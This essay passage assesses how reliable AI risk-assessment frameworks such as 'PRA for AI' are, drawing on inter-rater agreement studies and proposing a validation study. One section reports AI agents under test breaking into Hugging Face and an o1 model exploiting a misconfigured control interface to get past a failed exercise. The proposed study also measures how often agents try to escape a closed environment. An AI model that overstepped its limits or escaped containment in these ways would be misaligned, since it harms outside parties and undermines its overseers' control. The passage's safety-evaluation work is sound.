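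The teams that used probabilities ranked the hazardous scenarios similarly, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly. But ranking by probability and ranking by a deterministic approach could lead to completely different conclusions, so a shared ranking may depend on a shared method.

Some of the variation came from gaps in existing knowledge, and some from what Lauridsen and colleagues call "operational" choices, such as which failure database to use or what to leave out. They note that different analysts have often obtained significantly different results from the same computer program. In an earlier exercise on system reliability, each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. If a hospital team reports a range of 0.01% to 0.1%, a second team's estimate may therefore fall outside it.

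*Can we make maintenance decisions on risk analysis results?* (Backlund and Hannu, 2002) compares three independent risk analyses of one hydropower plant and also finds large differences in the analysts' approaches and conclusions. If the plant's owner had used one of these analyses to plan maintenance, the priorities would have depended on which analysts the owner had hired.

The analysts in those two studies could use different methods, but a common framework might not solve the problem. *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (2009), by Shebl and colleagues, compares two teams in the same London hospital trust that both used failure mode and effects analysis to assess the use of the same two antibiotics. In this method, a team lists how each step of a process could fail, then scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would detect it. Only 17% of the failures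 were common to both teams, and their scores also differed.

Potts and colleagues (2014) varied the method instead, in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They held two workshops in one day on the same clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One workshop used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72 hazards. The other used a structured series of "what if" questions and found 61. Each method found less than half of the other's hazards, and neither list overlapped much with the problems already known from investigations and staff interviews. Ideas from the first workshop could have carried over to the second and increased the overlap between the two lists.

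The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake. Suppose one hospital team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the hazards there are, the total is:

30 / 0.3 = 100

The two teams found 58 different hazards between them, so about 42 are still missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will find the obvious hazards, and that overlap lowers the estimate. The estimate also depends on someone deciding when two differently worded hazards are the same.

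These studies apply only partly to AI. Unlike an ammonia tank, an AI system can change while people study it, and AI assessors have fewer failure records and physical models than engineers do, which should make agreement harder. But PRA for AI gives every team the same list of aspects and the same scales, and its bands are wide enough to cover small differences in estimates. Two teams that estimated 0.02% and 0.09% would both record likelihood level 5. The antibiotic study is the closest match because both of its teams followed one procedure. It suggests that two PRA for AI teams might write mostly different scenarios but agree reasonably well on the grades of those they had both written.

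### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors who grade scenarios at random will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the assessors always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assessor assigned grades at random but used each grade as often as they actually did.

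In the invented example below, two assessors grade 100 scenarios as high or low risk. They agree on 88 in both columns.

| | Varied scenarios | Mostly high-risk scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high | 44 | 86 |
| Both say low | 44 | 2 |
| Only the first says high | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says high | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.18 |

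In the right-hand column, each assessor says "high" 92% of the time, so they would agree on most scenarios even without reading them. But they mostly can't pick out the exceptions, because they agreed on only two of the 14 scenarios that at least one of them rated low.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each of 57 treatment plans for rheumatology patients twice. The plans covered 19 fictional cases, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote one plan per case. The model scored how much harm a plan could do if it was wrong (its risk level), how well it followed medical guidelines, and how well the evidence supported its reasoning. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappas, which treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one.

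| Score | Same both times | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |
| Fit with guidelines | 84% | 0.79 |
| Support from evidence | 81% | 0.74 |

Risk level has the highest raw agreement and by far the lowest kappa, because the model graded 52 of the 57 plans as high-risk. Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to this lopsided set of cases and expects risk level to be more useful where the stakes vary. That may be right, but such a lopsided set gives almost no evidence that the model can tell a high-risk plan from a low-risk one. A test of PRA for AI could have the same problem if nearly all of its scenarios were catastrophes that everyone considered very unlikely.

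The study also shows how a reliable score can be invalid. On a scale from 1 to 3, the model gave GPT-4's plans an average of 2.11 for evidence and the specialists' plans 1.95. The specialists wrote briefly and drew on evidence outside the guideline the model had to use, so they got less credit, though their reasoning wasn't necessarily worse. The model would probably score them the same way on a third run, because running the same model again isn't an independent check.

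### Two assessors and 30 scores

Agreement between people is a harder test. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had two assessors score the same 15 security controls in KServe and vLLM, two open-source projects for running AI models. The controls included limits on who can use a service and automatic checks for known flaws. The assessors examined the same types of file in the same version of each project and scored each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). The table shows counts of their published scores.

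| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 0** | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **A gave 1** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **A gave 2** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| **A gave 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They gave the same score 18 times out of 30, or 60%. Chance would have produced 32%, so the unweighted kappa is:

(0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.41

Kappa rises to 0.58 if a two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement, and to 0.73 if it counts four times as much. All three figures describe the same 30 scores, so a kappa of 0.73 is hard to interpret without knowing the weighting. The sample is also small enough that, by a standard approximation, the unweighted kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.67.

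The assessors' scores were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time, which is the most favorable measure of their agreement. But the scale has only four levels, and the same scores assigned at random would have been that close 68% of the time. Half of the exact matches were cases where both assessors found nothing. Among the 21 controls for which at least one assessor found something, they agreed on nine.

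Huang and colleagues think these differences probably have little effect on the final results, because nearly all are only one level. That is doubtful, since seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control existed at all, and under the framework's rules, one missing core safeguard is enough to give an attack the highest feasibility rating. Many of the disagreements arose because a document described a safeguard but no file proved that anyone used it. The assessors settled unclear cases by keeping the lower score.

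After the scoring, a program completes the assessment, and Huang and colleagues proved that it behaves consistently for every possible combination of scores. For example, strengthening a control can never make an attack look easier. PRA for AI's matrix would benefit from similar checks, but such checks don't make the scores themselves more reliable. Assessors using PRA for AI also have a harder task than looking for evidence in a list of files, and adjacent likelihood levels on its scale usually differ by a factor of ten.

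### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Agreement was much worse when experts had to judge harm. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of potential harm.

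Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, where values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the severity figure to 0.41. Reaching 0.75, the conventional mark for excellent, would require averaging the ratings of 14 such psychiatrists, by the usual formula.

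These figures may understate how much the psychiatrists agreed. One of them averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, and such little variation lowers the intraclass correlation much as it lowers kappa. But the psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent ways. In interviews, one said they always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would drive people away. The third wanted attention to the user's culture and gave high marks for boundaries only when the AI system reminded users that it wasn't a professional.

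Adding more psychiatrists would make the average of these views steadier but would not show which one is right. PRA for AI avoids part of this problem by defining severity in deaths and money, so assessors know what they are estimating. For harms such as lost trust, assessors would face much the same problem as the psychiatrists.

A more worrying finding for risk matrices is that the ratings for severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues suspect that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. A matrix assumes that people judge the two separately, so if assessors raise both ratings because a scenario feels bad, the matrix counts the same feeling twice. Anyone testing PRA for AI could check for this by having some people grade severity and others grade likelihood.

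### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of foresight

Another way to check scenarios and threat models is to see whether they described anything like a real incident before it happened. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an outside company.

The 2025 paper on PRA for AI covered most of the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues warned that AI systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own, act outside their prescribed settings, and satisfy their objectives in ways their designers hadn't anticipated. Several systems could also interact in ways that nobody would predict from studying each one alone. In one worked example that comes fairly close, scripts copy themselves and exploit further flaws, but the example starts with careless developers using AI-written code.

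The setting, a routine test, is harder to find. It isn't among the examples of initiating events on PRA for AI's website, which are a hostile user who gets round safeguards, retraining that changes a system's behaviour, a mistake or invented fact, and a sudden jump in capabilities. The paper mainly treats tests as a source of evidence about danger, not as a place where the danger might begin. OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap, since it mostly covered what a model could do after release.

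OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model had also contained a warning. In a hacking exercise, the target failed to start, and the model found a misconfigured control interface on the test machine and used it to get the answer another way. The model stayed within OpenAI's systems, but an assessor who read this could have asked what would happen if a more capable model got further.

Hindsight makes judgements about forecasts too generous, including the judgement that this one was a partial success. In experiments that Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a little-known historical conflict ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who hadn't been told did. Someone who knows about Hugging Face will likewise read old warnings about "unanticipated" behaviour as predictions.

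Large collections of scenarios make this worse, because a repository with 1,725 risks will contain something resembling almost any accident. Researchers could correct for this by describing the real break-in and several invented incidents in equal detail, then asking people who don't know which is real to look for matches among the old scenarios. If the invented incidents match just as well, the scenarios were too vague to count as predictions. It may be hard to find people who haven't heard of the break-in, but language models whose training data ended before July 2026 could do some of the matching.

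Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that anyone's probabilities were accurate. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied published probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether a company thought an incident like this had a 1% chance or a 50% chance. A single incident is also a selective sample, because it leaves out the scenarios that people took seriously but that didn't happen.

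### How far anyone has tested PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible and that subjective judgement makes rigorous validation difficult. They call validating estimates for rare events a significant hurdle. They argue that the framework still improves validity by structuring assessors' reasoning and exposing their assumptions to criticism.

Clear documentation should help people find mistakes, but only if somebody looks for them, and it doesn't make a guess more accurate. The support reported so far is a review by experts from high-risk industries and risk assessment. The experts liked how the framework breaks up scenarios and documents uncertainty, and their comments on the consistency of estimates led to revisions. This is evidence that experienced people find the method sensible, but the review didn't measure whether two teams would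 get the same result.

The paper describes the workbook as undergoing initial user testing, with case studies to follow. It proposes public assessments of the latest models, and suggests tracking assessors' accuracy against observable indicators and *hindcasting*, which means applying a method to a past case using only what people knew at the time. The status section of PRA for AI's website lists only the alpha workbook and the preprint, with no case study or reliability test.

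### A study that would settle more

A useful study would need several teams for each method, because with one team each, a difference in results could come from either the method or the people. Researchers could recruit 30 teams of three and randomly assign ten to use PRA for AI at its recommended tier, ten to use STPA, and ten to work without a framework but with the same information and number of hours. Each group of ten would provide 45 pairs of teams to compare, whereas the antibiotic study had one pair.

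The scan reader would be a good first subject, and the study could run as follows:

1. The organisers plant 20 flaws in the system and in the description of how hospitals use it, then count how many each team finds.
2. Every team grades the same 60 written scenarios, chosen to cover a wide range of severity and likelihood. This separates disagreement about grades from disagreement about which hazards to pursue, and it avoids a lopsided set.
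3. Every team predicts things that the hospitals can count within two years, such as how many scans doctors will reread and how many clots they will miss.
4. Three months later, half of the teams grade the 60 scenarios again without seeing their old grades.

The STPA teams would need a likelihood scale for the second step, since STPA doesn't supply one. The organisers should publish their pass marks before they start, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a kappa of 0.4 was good enough.

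If the teams using PRA for AI found no more planted flaws than the teams without a framework, going through its list of aspects would be hard to justify. If they found many more but rated the same scenario three risk levels apart, people should use the framework as a checklist and ignore its ratings. If they agreed with one another but predicted badly, they would probably share a bias that more discussion within teams wouldn't fix.

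The researchers could then repeat the study with a general-purpose AI agent, using staged tests in a closed environment to get the quickest results. Each team would first predict how often the agent tries to leave that environment and how often it succeeds. The researchers would have answers within days, and could run enough tests to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance. They still couldn't check the probability of a global catastrophe, but they would know whether the assessors can predict the steps that might lead to one.

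If each team spent a week on the scan reader, the teams' work would total 90 person-weeks, or about two years of one person's time. A large AI developer could easily pay for that, but somebody else should run the study.
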